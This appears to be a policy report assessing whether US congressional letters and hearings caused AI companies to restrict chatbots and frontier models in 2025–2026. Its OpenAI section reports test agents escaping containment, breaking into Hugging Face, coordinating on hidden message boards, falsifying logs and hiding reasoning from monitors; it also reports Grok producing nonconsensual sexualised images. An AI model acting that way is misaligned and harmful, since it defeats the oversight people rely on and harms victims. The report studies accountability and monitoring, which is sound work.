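Between August 2025 and January 2026, Meta, OpenAI, Character.AI, Google and xAI each restricted a chatbot or image generator while US senators were questioning the company or its competitors. Only Google seems to have acted almost entirely because of a senator, and its change did little to fix the fault. In the other four cases, journalists, bereaved parents or regulators had acted first, and several of them could harm the company more than a senator could.

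| Case | First exposure | Legislators' main step | Company's main changes | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's chatbots | Reuters report, 14 August 2025 | Senate investigation, 15 August 2025 | Deleted rules, early August 2025 | 2 |
| | | | Retrained chatbots, late August 2025 | 3 |
| | | | Announced a pause in teenagers' access to AI characters, 23 January 2026 | 4 |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | Raine lawsuit, 26 August 2025 | Senate hearing, 16 September 2025 | Launched parental controls, 29 September 2025 | 3 |
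| Character.AI | Garcia lawsuit, 22 October 2024 | GUARD Act, 28 October 2025 | Announced an end to open-ended chat for minors, 29 October 2025 | 4 |
| Google's Gemma | Senate hearing, 29 October 2025 | Senator's letter, 30 October 2025 | Withdrew the model from one website, 31 October 2025 | 4 |
| xAI's Grok | Users' posts, late December 2025 | Letter to Apple and Google, 9 January 2026 | Limited image requests on X to subscribers, 9 January 2026 | 4 |
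| | | | Blocked some edits of real people, 14 January 2026 | 3 |

### Meta deletes its rules before any senator asks

On 14 August 2025, the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz revealed that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, which were more than 200 pages long.

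Horwitz had sent Meta questions earlier that month, and the company had already deleted the passages about flirting and romantic role play with children. A spokesman called those passages erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies. Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had flagged, and it refused to provide the updated document. The deletion was a grade 2 correction, and legislators deserve no credit for it because none had yet seen the rules.

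Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism, opened an investigation the next day. In his letter, included in the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Kids Deserve Protection* (2025), he gave Meta until 19 September to produce every version of the rules and its safety reviews and incident reports. He also asked for documents showing who had decided to remove the passages, when and why. Those records would be the best evidence of why Meta acted, but the company handed over only some of what he requested, according to BABL AI's *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta’s AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns*. Zuckerberg declined to testify.

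Others were pressing Meta at the same time. In a letter dated 19 August, senators warned that children might not understand what they were giving away when they confided in a chatbot (Office of Senator Schatz, 2025). On 25 August, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies about children's safety. By the end of the month, Meta had said it would train its chatbots to avoid sexual content, self-harm and eating disorders when talking to teenagers. This was a grade 3 correction, but senators can claim only part of the credit, because the attorneys general wanted much the same thing and could sue.

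An earlier letter from a senator, sent without a scandal behind it, achieved little. In September 2023 Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, asked Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots and to say whether it had studied their effects on young people. Meta replied a month later but kept the chatbots open to teenagers and did not answer the question about research, according to a second letter that Markey (2025) sent on 8 September. He repeated the request in that letter, and Meta partly granted it within five months.

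On 14 October 2025 Meta promised to model its chatbots' answers to teenagers on film ratings. Three days later it announced in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025) that parents would be able to switch off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters, which are chatbots with invented personalities, and see which topics the teenagers discussed. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told Fortune (2025) that such announcements were partly about "forestalling legislation that Meta doesn't want to see". The economic theory of regulatory threat would predict that motive, but Golin was campaigning for the legislation and had no inside knowledge of Meta's reasons.

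On 23 January 2026, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide until it had built a new version with the parental controls. Teenagers could still use its general AI assistant, so Markey got only part of what he had asked for. But this was a grade 4 correction, by far the largest that Meta made.

The courts probably influenced Meta's pause on teen access to its AI characters more than the Senate did. Meta was due to stand trial in Los Angeles the following week over its apps' harm to children, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* (2026). A second trial, brought by New Mexico's attorney general, began on 2 February. Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026) reported that Meta's lawyers were trying to keep evidence about the chatbots out of that trial, and that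 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, and the Texas attorney general were also investigating. Hawley's deadline for documents had passed four months before the pause. Meta attributed the pause to a new version of the characters, which does not explain why it had to remove the old version first.

The New Mexico case also led to the first binding rule. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and imposed $375 million in penalties. Judge Bryan Biedscheid's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, 2026), dated 6 August, requires Meta to prevent under-18s in the state from having romantic or sexualised exchanges with its chatbots. Adults may not use the chatbots to simulate such exchanges with a minor. Biedscheid was unimpressed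 by Meta's "exasperated surprise" that teenagers did not use the chatbots as instructed, since Meta had spent much of the trial explaining how teenagers get around its other safeguards.

The order protects children only in New Mexico and sets no deadline for the new safety features, and Meta said it would appeal, according to PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*. Later in August, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years to settle with 51 other attorneys general. That agreement has no equivalent ban on romantic chatbot conversations, an omission that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, criticized in Gioino (2026), *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*. Teenagers outside New Mexico therefore still depended mainly on Meta's own policies. By 5 October 2026, Meta was adding supervision tools to its separate Meta AI app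 that show parents the topics their children ask about but not the conversations, according to Hutchinson (2026), *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*.

### OpenAI promises parental controls before the hearing

On 26 August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide for months. OpenAI acknowledged the same day that its safeguards could weaken during long conversations, and said it would soon introduce parental controls. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, promised the controls within a month and said the work was already under way.

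Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on chatbots two weeks later, on 16 September. Matthew Raine testified, as did Megan Garcia, whose son had died after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot. OpenAI's chief executive did not testify, but that day he published *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025), which set out how the company would treat users under 18. *OpenAI will apply new restrictions to ChatGPT users under 18* (Brandom, 2025) reported that ChatGPT would no longer flirt with these users and that OpenAI would tighten its rules on conversations about self-harm. The company also described a system for estimating a user's age from how they use ChatGPT, so that it could apply the stricter rules to teenagers who had not given their real age.

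OpenAI then introduced parental controls on 29 September. This was the third announcement about teenagers in two weeks (J, 2025, *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*). A parent can link their account to a teenager's and change the teenager's settings, according to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls*. OpenAI began using age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026.

The hearing cannot have been the original cause of the parental controls, because OpenAI had promised them on the day of the lawsuit. It may well have determined when Altman announced the other changes. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025), also published on 16 September, mentions two weeks of wider talks with experts, advocacy groups and policymakers. Those talks began around the time of the company's promise to parents, a week after the lawsuit was filed.

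Regulators had more power over OpenAI than the senators did. On 5 September the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have gone to court to stop OpenAI's planned restructuring, wrote to the company about the deaths of young users. On 11 September the FTC issued legally binding orders requiring seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI and xAI, to explain how they tested companion chatbots and limited the chatbots' effects on children.

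Hawley seemed to share this view of what moves companies. At the hearing he promoted a bill that would let victims sue, and said the companies would not change until they faced a jury (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *ICYMI*). Two days later he demanded documents from several more companies about their chatbots (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025)). OpenAI released its parental controls eleven days after that, within the deadline it had set before the hearing.

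The new rules for teenagers were a grade 2 correction, and the parental controls and age prediction were grade 3. OpenAI did not withdraw ChatGPT from teenagers or delay a model. The parental controls work only if a parent sets them up and the teenager agrees to link their accounts. Age prediction reaches more people, but OpenAI had a commercial reason to want it. In October 2025 Altman said that age checks would let the company relax its restrictions for adults, including the one on erotica. That commercial benefit makes age prediction more likely to last, but it also makes it weaker evidence that the company was yielding to senators.

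Attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in 2026. By then its protections had lasted well beyond the hearing, but the lawsuits and investigations had also continued, so nobody could tell whether the company would have kept the protections without that scrutiny.

### Character.AI shuts out minors a day after a bill

Character.AI lets users talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or companions. Megan Garcia sued the company in Florida on 22 October 2024, eight months after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. More families sued that December, and the Texas attorney general opened an investigation. Before Congress had taken much interest, the company introduced a separate model for teenagers in December 2024 and began sending activity reports to parents in March 2025.

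In April 2025 Senators Alex Padilla and Peter Welch asked Character.AI and two similar companies how they protected children. Character.AI kept its chatbots open to teenagers. Garcia testified to Hawley's subcommittee in September, five days after the FTC's order. On 13 October California enacted SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to take precautions with minors and lets people sue if violations harm them.

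On 28 October Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors and make companies verify users' ages. The next day Character.AI announced that under-18s would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then it would limit them to two hours of chat a day and lower that limit over time. They could still use other features, such as making videos and stories with characters.

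One day was too little time for Character.AI to plan removing its main product for a whole age group, although the timing makes the decision look like a concession to the bill. The company could have known that the bill was coming, since Hawley had been promising legislation for weeks, and it may have chosen the date accordingly. It cited news reports and questions from regulators, which fits the FTC order and the state investigations better than the bill, although a company might prefer not to say that it feared a ban.

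The lawsuits were probably the largest cause. Garcia and other families were asking courts to hold the company liable for deaths and injuries, and teenagers' continued use of the chatbots could have led to more claims. Dawn reported that in January 2026 Character.AI settled cases in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms, along with Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders.

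The GUARD Act helps explain why Character.AI chose a ban rather than another filter. The bill would have banned the product for minors, which lowered the value of continuing to offer it to them. The company also had relatively little to lose, since fewer than a tenth of its users said they were under 18, although the real share may have been higher because children lie about their age. OpenAI, which has a large market for ChatGPT among students, responded to many of the same pressures without excluding teenagers. The comparison suggests that legislators and regulators could persuade companies to do something about minors, but that how much the companies did depended largely on the value of those customers.

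Character.AI's ban was a grade 4 correction and the most complete of the five, because every user the company could identify as a minor lost the feature that parents had complained about. The ban's weakness was that it relied on the company's age checks, so a 15-year-old who passes for an adult still gets the adult product.

### Google withdraws Gemma from one website

Gemma is a family of open-weight models from Google. In 2025 people could also try it without installing anything on AI Studio, a Google website for software developers. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 29 October, Senator Marsha Blackburn asked a Google executive about false allegations that the company's AI had produced about Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who had sued Google a week earlier. The executive replied that such errors were a known problem and that Google was working to reduce them.

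Blackburn wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, the next day with her own complaint about the company's Gemma model. When asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, the model had produced a fabricated allegation, supposedly from an old election campaign, with links that did not support it. Blackburn told Google to shut the model down until the company could control it, and demanded answers by 6 November.

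Google removed Gemma from AI Studio on 31 October. It said non-developers had been using the site to ask Gemma factual questions, which Google had not intended the model for.

The attribution tests support Blackburn's influence more strongly than that of legislators in any of the other cases. Google removed Gemma from the site a day after her letter. Starbuck's lawsuit could also have prompted the removal, but Google had left Gemma up for more than a week after the suit was filed, and no regulator was demanding its removal. Starbuck had also complained about Google's consumer chatbot, Gemini, which stayed online. Other companies' models also invented facts about people, but those companies did not withdraw them that week.

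But the withdrawal was a small sacrifice for Google and changed almost nothing about the model. Developers could still reach Gemma through Google's programming interface, and anyone could still download it. Copies downloaded before the letter still work in late 2026. The withdrawal protects people without technical skills from some false answers by making Gemma harder for them to use. Developers, though, could still build the model, with the same fault, into products that reach those people.

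The correction formally counts as grade 4 because Google withdrew a model from a service, but a new filter inside Gemma would have better protected anyone the model might defame. Blackburn was also complaining about statements about herself, which raises a separate question about improper pressure.

### Grok keeps producing the images

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), replies publicly to users who address it in public posts on Musk's social network, X. In late December 2025, soon after X added a button for editing pictures with Grok, users began asking it to undress women, and some children, in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

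Foreign authorities acted before the US Senate did. On 2 January 2026 India's technology ministry gave X 72 hours to deal with the images. On 5 January Ofcom, the British communications regulator, demanded an explanation by 9 January. On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to keep its documents about Grok.

X made its first change on 9 January, the day of Ofcom's deadline, when it stopped Grok from making images for non-paying users who asked in public replies. Those users could still get images from the Grok app and website. The same day, Senators Ron Wyden, Ben Ray Luján and Ed Markey published a letter asking Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores until X fixed the problem. As with Libra, the senators were pressing companies that the developer depended on. Apple and Google did not remove either app, though they may have warned xAI privately. X was already introducing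 the restriction when the senators published their letter, so the letter cannot explain it.

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did so a day later. On 12 January Ofcom, which can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, opened a formal investigation. On 13 January the US Senate passed a bill that would let people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves, and on 14 January California's attorney general announced an investigation. Later that day X said it had stopped Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, a restriction that also covered paying users. X also said it would block Grok from generating such images in places where they were illegal.

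Both restrictions were corrections, because no authority had ordered a worldwide change. The second, a new filter, did more than the first, which limited access to paying users, even though a filter counts as grade 3 and a limit on access as grade 4. Regulators deserve most of the credit for both because they acted earlier and could use investigations, fines and blocking orders. Legislators probably had some influence on the second change through the deepfake bill, but their share is impossible to measure because so many threats arrived within five days.

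The fix was also incomplete. X had fixed the most visible part of the problem, as Grok's public account had stopped producing sexualised images in bulk, but Grok still met most requests for them when Reuters tested it in the second half of January. Nine reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised versions, telling Grok that the people shown had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in the first round and 29 of 43 (67%) in a second round later that month. Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta all refused nearly identical requests.

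The sample was small and the reporters were trying to make the safeguard fail, so the percentages do not measure how often ordinary users succeeded. But the other companies' refusals show that a stricter filter was feasible. The European Commission opened its own formal investigation of X on 26 January.

In October 2026 the speaker of the New York City Council, Julie Menin, reported that Grok still produced sexualised images of her, nine months after X announced the block. SpaceXAI had to answer for this under subpoena at the council's hearing that month. One person's test cannot measure how often the block fails, but it shows that the block either never fully worked or did not fully last.

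### What separates a quick fix from a lasting one

The quickest corrections closely matched the complaints. Meta deleted the passages about children that a reporter had asked about and left others unrevised. Google removed Gemma from the website where non-developers were asking it questions, and X changed Grok's public replies first. Each company could announce a fix within days because it had chosen the smallest change that addressed the publicized complaint. Companies find it harder to present such a partial fix as a solution when a senator asks them to stop a specific output everywhere they offer the model, including in their apps and programming interface.

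Someone also has to check whether the products change. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* could report only the pledges of August 2025 to put more controls on chatbots' conversations with minors. Tests by outsiders showed more about how the products behaved. Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that rates technology for families, had found Meta AI helping test accounts for teenagers to plan dangerous activities and dismissing requests for support. Hawley's demand for Meta's internal safety reviews could have added evidence unavailable to outsiders, but only if the company had complied fully and the subcommittee had published what it learned.

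Repeating a test takes little effort. The Reuters reporters needed two rounds of requests to show that X's announcement overstated the fix, and Menin only had to try the tool again. A committee could ask a company to rerun its own tests three and twelve months after a promised change, and have an independent evaluator repeat them.

Enforceable duties give a company a reason to keep a safeguard after public attention fades. Meta's settlement with the attorneys general provides for an independent auditor to check its compliance for five years, according to Gioino. The agreement covers matters such as time limits and night-time use, so the auditor will not enforce a ban on romantic chatbots. Biedscheid ordered that ban in New Mexico but with weaker oversight, refusing to appoint a monitor because the state had not said clearly enough what the monitor would measure. The state has to find violations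 itself and return to court.

Courts also hesitate to place burdens on one company that its competitors don't face. Judge Biedscheid of the New Mexico First Judicial District Court agreed that endless scrolling and videos that play automatically contributed to compulsive use by teenagers, but he declined to ban them on Meta's apps alone. He thought legislators or the executive branch should be the ones to change features used across the industry. Such a ban might also have conflicted with free speech law and with the federal law that protects websites from liability for what users post.

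Legislators can impose the same duty on every company at once by passing a law. California's SB 243 has applied to companion chatbots since January 2026, whether or not their operators had received a senator's letter. Since May 2026, the federal Take It Down Act has required platforms such as X to remove intimate images published without consent, including those made with AI, within 48 hours of a valid request. That law helps victims after publication but does not require Grok to block requests to create the images. By August 2026, Torrez was drafting a state law on chatbots and minors, even though New Mexico had already won its order against Meta.

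## What have Congress's inquiries into frontier models changed?

Members of Congress have obtained information and a few promises from the developers of frontier models, but have not clearly caused any developer to delay, restrict or withdraw a model. Their largest inquiry concerns OpenAI, whose AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into another company's systems in July 2026. OpenAI changed how it trains and tests models after the break-in, but it began several of the biggest changes before any member is known to have written to it.

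### Llama, early access and Altman's testimony

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a language model, to approved researchers. Within days the full model was on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could download it. On 6 June Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, then the chair and senior Republican of a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, sent Mark Zuckerberg nine questions to answer by 15 June. They asked what risks Meta had assessed, who had made the decision to release the model, and whether Meta had considered keeping it on its own servers. They also asked if Meta had a policy on which models were too capable to publish. In their letter, reproduced in Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), they complained that Meta had disclosed much less about its testing than OpenAI had for GPT-4.

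Six weeks later, on 18 July, Meta released Llama 2 and let almost anyone download the weights, including for commercial use. This time it published a long account of its safety testing, a version trained to refuse harmful requests, and a list of forbidden uses. These met some of the senators' complaints, but Meta had been training Llama 2 since January, so it had probably planned much of the safety work before they wrote. On the larger question of who should get the weights, Meta moved further in the direction that had worried them. The senators had asked mostly about the earlier model, which nobody could withdraw any more, and had asked about the next one only in general terms.

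A July 2024 letter looks more successful. Five senators wrote to OpenAI after reports that it had rushed its safety tests and restricted what employees could tell regulators. According to CryptoSlate's *US lawmakers demand clarity on OpenAI safety practices in joint letter*, they asked about its governance, employment practices and cybersecurity, and whether it would let government agencies test its next major model before release. About ten days later, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute, then the government's testing body, early access to that model.

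Altman described talks that were already underway, so the letter may have hastened the announcement without causing the agreement. The institute also signed a similar agreement with Anthropic that August, although the senators had written only to OpenAI. The institute's own efforts to get access to models therefore explain the two agreements better than the letter does.

The agreement lasted longer than the senators' attention to it, though the public may be getting less from it. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and OpenAI renegotiated the agreement the next year. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that the center had received orders to stop publishing its test findings (Budd, 2026).

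Altman's testimony over the same years shows that a position taken at a hearing does little to commit a company. In May 2023 he told Blumenthal's subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke the licences. In May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June 2026 he was still urging lawmakers to reject such approvals and to fund testing by the Commerce Department instead. Altman may have changed his mind, perhaps because of competition from China. But by 2025 Republicans also controlled Congress and the White House and had little interest in licensing, so OpenAI no longer gained much by offering to accept it.

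### Four sets of questions about one breach

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing for hacking ability had escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had lowered the models' safeguards for the test. Most of the attack came from agents running on a research prototype that the company never meant to release.

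In the first known letter from Congress, Republican Andy Ogles and Democrat Delia Ramirez asked OpenAI on 31 July for a briefing as soon as possible (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar and 28 other House Democrats followed with 23 questions, many in several parts (Office of Representative Casar, 2026).

The Senate took it up a month later, when Hawley, who also chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation with a letter on 9 September. He asked 16 questions and demanded a wide range of documents, as Solender and Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*. Blumenthal (2026) sent seven questions of his own the same day. On 10 September Senator Chris Van Hollen called on OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the access they needed to assess its models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties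 question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

| Who asked, and by when | Carrying on after warnings | Information withheld | Conduct of models inside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| House Democrats, 24 August | When could OpenAI have stopped the attack, and on what basis did it resume any training? | Publish the logs | Were the same models in use elsewhere in the company? How often in the past year had one exceeded its permissions? |
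| Blumenthal, 24 September | Why release GPT-6 Astra weeks after the breach? | Did OpenAI restrict the outside investigators? | List every case of agents escaping containment |
| Hawley, 1 October | Why did tests continue after early signs of trouble? | Why did the investigators get only limited access? | List every such incident since the company's founding |
| Van Hollen, immediately | | Give federal agencies access | |

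Hawley's most serious charge was that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and "let the evaluations continue anyway". OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), supports part of this. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July OpenAI rebuilt the software the agents had been exploiting and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board.

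Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, concluded that OpenAI's timeline supports the charge. The timeline does show that some employees knew something was wrong. But OpenAI maintains that the leaders who handled the July security problem did not know about the message board or understand its importance. MeriTalk pointed out that METR's outside assessment did not establish when the company became aware of the behaviour. Messages between the staff involved could settle the matter, and the documents Hawley requested include communications.

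Hawley also complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" about the prototype, and that the outside investigators could not question the prototype, even though it was involved in 95% of the attack activity. OpenAI could have had good reasons for some of the redactions, such as protecting trade secrets or hiding unrepaired software flaws. But it could also give those reasons for redacting embarrassing facts, and nobody can tell without seeing the full text.

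The House Democrats asked the most precise questions about internal deployment, asking which internal systems a compromised model could use to influence the training or safety testing of a later one. They also asked about a model that OpenAI released in February 2026 without safeguards that its own safety framework prescribed, although it had rated the model as high risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI justified the omission by saying the model could not act independently for long periods, but admitted that it lacked a robust way to test for that ability.

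### What OpenAI handed over

OpenAI answered the House Democrats on 31 August, a week late, and Casar's office published the reply. The company mainly referred them to material already available, including a conference presentation, its incident report and the outside assessment. In a follow-up letter, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient but acknowledged that it revealed serious security errors, such as poor isolation of the test environment.

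The reply did not include the logs. Casar listed nine questions OpenAI had not answered, including how often its models had reached the internet without permission and whether it had told any government agency about the breach. One footnote mentioned earlier activity in May and June without describing it or giving a count. Casar set a new deadline of 15 September.

Casar had sent Anthropic a similar letter about breaches by its own models. Anthropic replied on time, on 24 August. But according to Office of Representative Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), it too withheld its logs, failed to answer most of the questions fully, and did not say how many times a model used inside the company had gone beyond its limits. Although Anthropic has supported state safety laws and OpenAI has been warier of regulation, both refused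 to provide much the same information. They had little to fear from refusing, since Casar's party was in the minority.

Hawley belonged to the majority, but OpenAI's public response to the Senate was no more forthcoming. A spokesman told reporters that the company had already investigated extensively and published a detailed report. His statement did not address Hawley's complaint about what the report left out or Van Hollen's request for agency access.

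Hawley held a hearing on 30 September, the day before his deadline. One witness, METR president Chris Painter, told senators that agents often work too fast for people to supervise them closely, so companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems. He asked for more public reporting of such incidents, and several senators agreed. Hawley argued that developers should be liable for faulty products, as other manufacturers are. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

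By early December, neither answers to Hawley's questions nor a subpoena had become public. OpenAI may still have responded, because committees often receive documents without announcing it. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) had predicted in September that OpenAI would probably not comply, and dismissed the investigation as a mild concession to public opposition to AI. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the prediction was reasonable given how OpenAI had treated the House Democrats.

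Congress can get more from a chief executive by questioning him in person than Casar got by letter. On 1 December, Jensen Huang of Nvidia testified privately under oath for nearly 12 hours before leaders of two House committees investigating how the company's chips had reached China. According to the senior Democrat present, Huang acknowledged that some American AI chips had been diverted there, which he had previously denied. He also said he had regularly deleted messages, including some exchanged with President Trump, and promised to keep them from then on. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reported that he often said he did not know or could not recall. Even so, committee members could follow up an evasive answer immediately, whereas Casar had to write another letter and wait.

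### Which changes came before the letters

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What members of Congress had sent by then |
|---|---|---|
| 21–29 July | Tightened controls on research systems, shut down the prototype, hired outside advisers, arranged an outside assessment and promised a technical report | No known letter |
| 18 August | Confirmed a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest planned run on hold and announced a rewrite of its safety framework | Ogles and Ramirez's request; House Democrats' 23 questions |
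| 26 August | Published the technical report and new monitoring rules | The same |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra | Casar's follow-up letter |
| 9 September | Called for mandatory national safety rules | Hawley's and Blumenthal's letters, dated the same day |

Members of Congress deserve little credit for the July measures. OpenAI (2026) described the tighter controls on the day it admitted responsibility, and a week later said it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype. On 24 July it promised to publish a technical report, as other AI executives were publicly demanding more details (Fortune, 2026). Altman did discuss the breach with lawmakers in Washington at the end of the month (The American Bazaar, 2026), so they may have had some influence in private. But OpenAI already had strong reasons to act, because its own agents had taken over part of its research network and it did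 not yet know what else they had done.

The training pause also began before the House Democrats wrote. In an interview published on 28 July, Altman said OpenAI had paused training after detecting the breach. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful actions, for two weeks on models it planned to release. OpenAI said it was also being cautious because the forthcoming Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety framework. The pause comes closest to a grade 4 correction because it probably delayed a release, but the breach and OpenAI's own rules explain it well enough.

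The rewrite of OpenAI's framework is harder to attribute to Congress. OpenAI announced the rewrite eight days after the House Democrats asked how it was complying with the existing version. But state attorneys general were also pressing the company, and had told it on 4 August to preserve evidence (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). OpenAI denied that it was simply reacting to the breach. It needed new rules in any case, because it had written most of the framework in 2023, when the most dangerous abilities were still hypothetical.

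OpenAI's rewrite of its framework may not improve it. The company had dissolved the team responsible for the framework in July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The new text will matter more than the announcement, because California's law will require OpenAI to follow whatever it publishes.

OpenAI's monitoring rules of 26 August were more definite. They require chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The House Democrats had asked whether OpenAI monitored its tests by default, so the rules address one of their concerns. But OpenAI had promised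 better monitoring on 21 July, and its investigation had found that these monitors were not running during the attack, so the company would probably have turned them on without pressure from Congress.

The letters did not stop OpenAI's next release. The House Democrats had asked whether the forthcoming model would go through new safety checks, and Casar told OpenAI on 2 September that its answers were inadequate. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the next day. According to Blumenthal, the company disclosed that Astra was "less monitorable" than earlier models and showed signs of hiding its reasoning when it knew it was being watched. This is a concern because the response to the breach relied heavily on reading models' reasoning. OpenAI may have judged that Astra's other safeguards made up for the reduced monitorability, and the UK's AISI had tested the model before release, but Blumenthal was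 right to ask for an explanation.

OpenAI called for national rules on the same day that Hawley and Blumenthal wrote, probably too soon to be replying to them. The company asked Congress for testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. That same week, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill, with Casar as its House sponsor, to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a regulator had set safety rules. The threat of legislation may have moved OpenAI's public position further than the inquiries did, since a developer facing such a bill has good reason to suggest a milder one. Even so, OpenAI did not ask for the licensing that Altman had proposed in 2023.

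Congress's role in OpenAI's September pause in training and testing is harder to determine. The pause may have come after the senators' letters, but an Anthropic researcher had also just resigned with a public warning about both companies, and outsiders were still finding websites that OpenAI's agents had used to communicate. California's lawsuit in November and the European Commission's reported plans for an investigation have since added to the pressure, so it will be even harder to attribute OpenAI's next actions to Congress.

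### Why internal tests are harder to influence than products

Reporters could check X's announcement that it had restricted Grok by typing in a request, but nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the test that went wrong in July. The public found out because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible. Researchers later found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had left nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, legislators might never have heard of them. Blumenthal quoted an employee who told *Time* that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company.

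A company also loses fewer customers over a failed test than over a failed product. OpenAI reported that the breach did not affect customers' data or how its products worked, and customers could not boycott a prototype that was not for sale. The breach did delay the company's research, but only because OpenAI chose to stop work, and it could choose to resume.

After a chatbot scandal, legislators can also ask for the wrong fix by demanding that the developer turn its safeguards on. OpenAI had deliberately turned some of them off to find out how much damage its models could do, which helps it decide which safeguards a released model needs. When it later ran the same test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls, the models were over 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure around them. Running the original test under those conditions would have been safer but would have revealed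 less about what the models could do without those controls.

Monitoring involves less of this trade-off, if any. OpenAI estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company improved the monitors using what it learned from this attack. It still suggests that a committee would do better to ask how a developer monitors and contains its tests than to object to dangerous tests in general.

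Timing is another difficulty, because the important decisions about an internal test are usually over by the time legislators hear of it. Facebook paused Instagram Kids three days before a hearing, but it had a planned product to pause and a deadline for doing so. An internal test has no launch date. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that scrutinises OpenAI's restructuring, lists several decisions that employees made: how to test a model of unknown ability, whether to supervise it, what to do when agents conspired to escape, and how soon to resume. The campaign argues that state attorneys general already hold commitments from OpenAI covering such decisions. If so, they can press the company on its internal conduct with more authority than a member of Congress asking questions. Congress could still ask about the standing rules, such as who may stop a test and who must approve restarting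 it. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on both.

The logs would be the best evidence of what happened, but they are awkward to publish because they contain methods for breaking into real systems and may contain working passwords. They are also not entirely reliable, because agents falsified some records of their own actions. A committee could have read them in closed session with technical help, and OpenAI would have had a weaker case for refusing. Casar had no committee to receive them and asked OpenAI to release them publicly.

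## What did AI companies concede in New York and London in October 2026?

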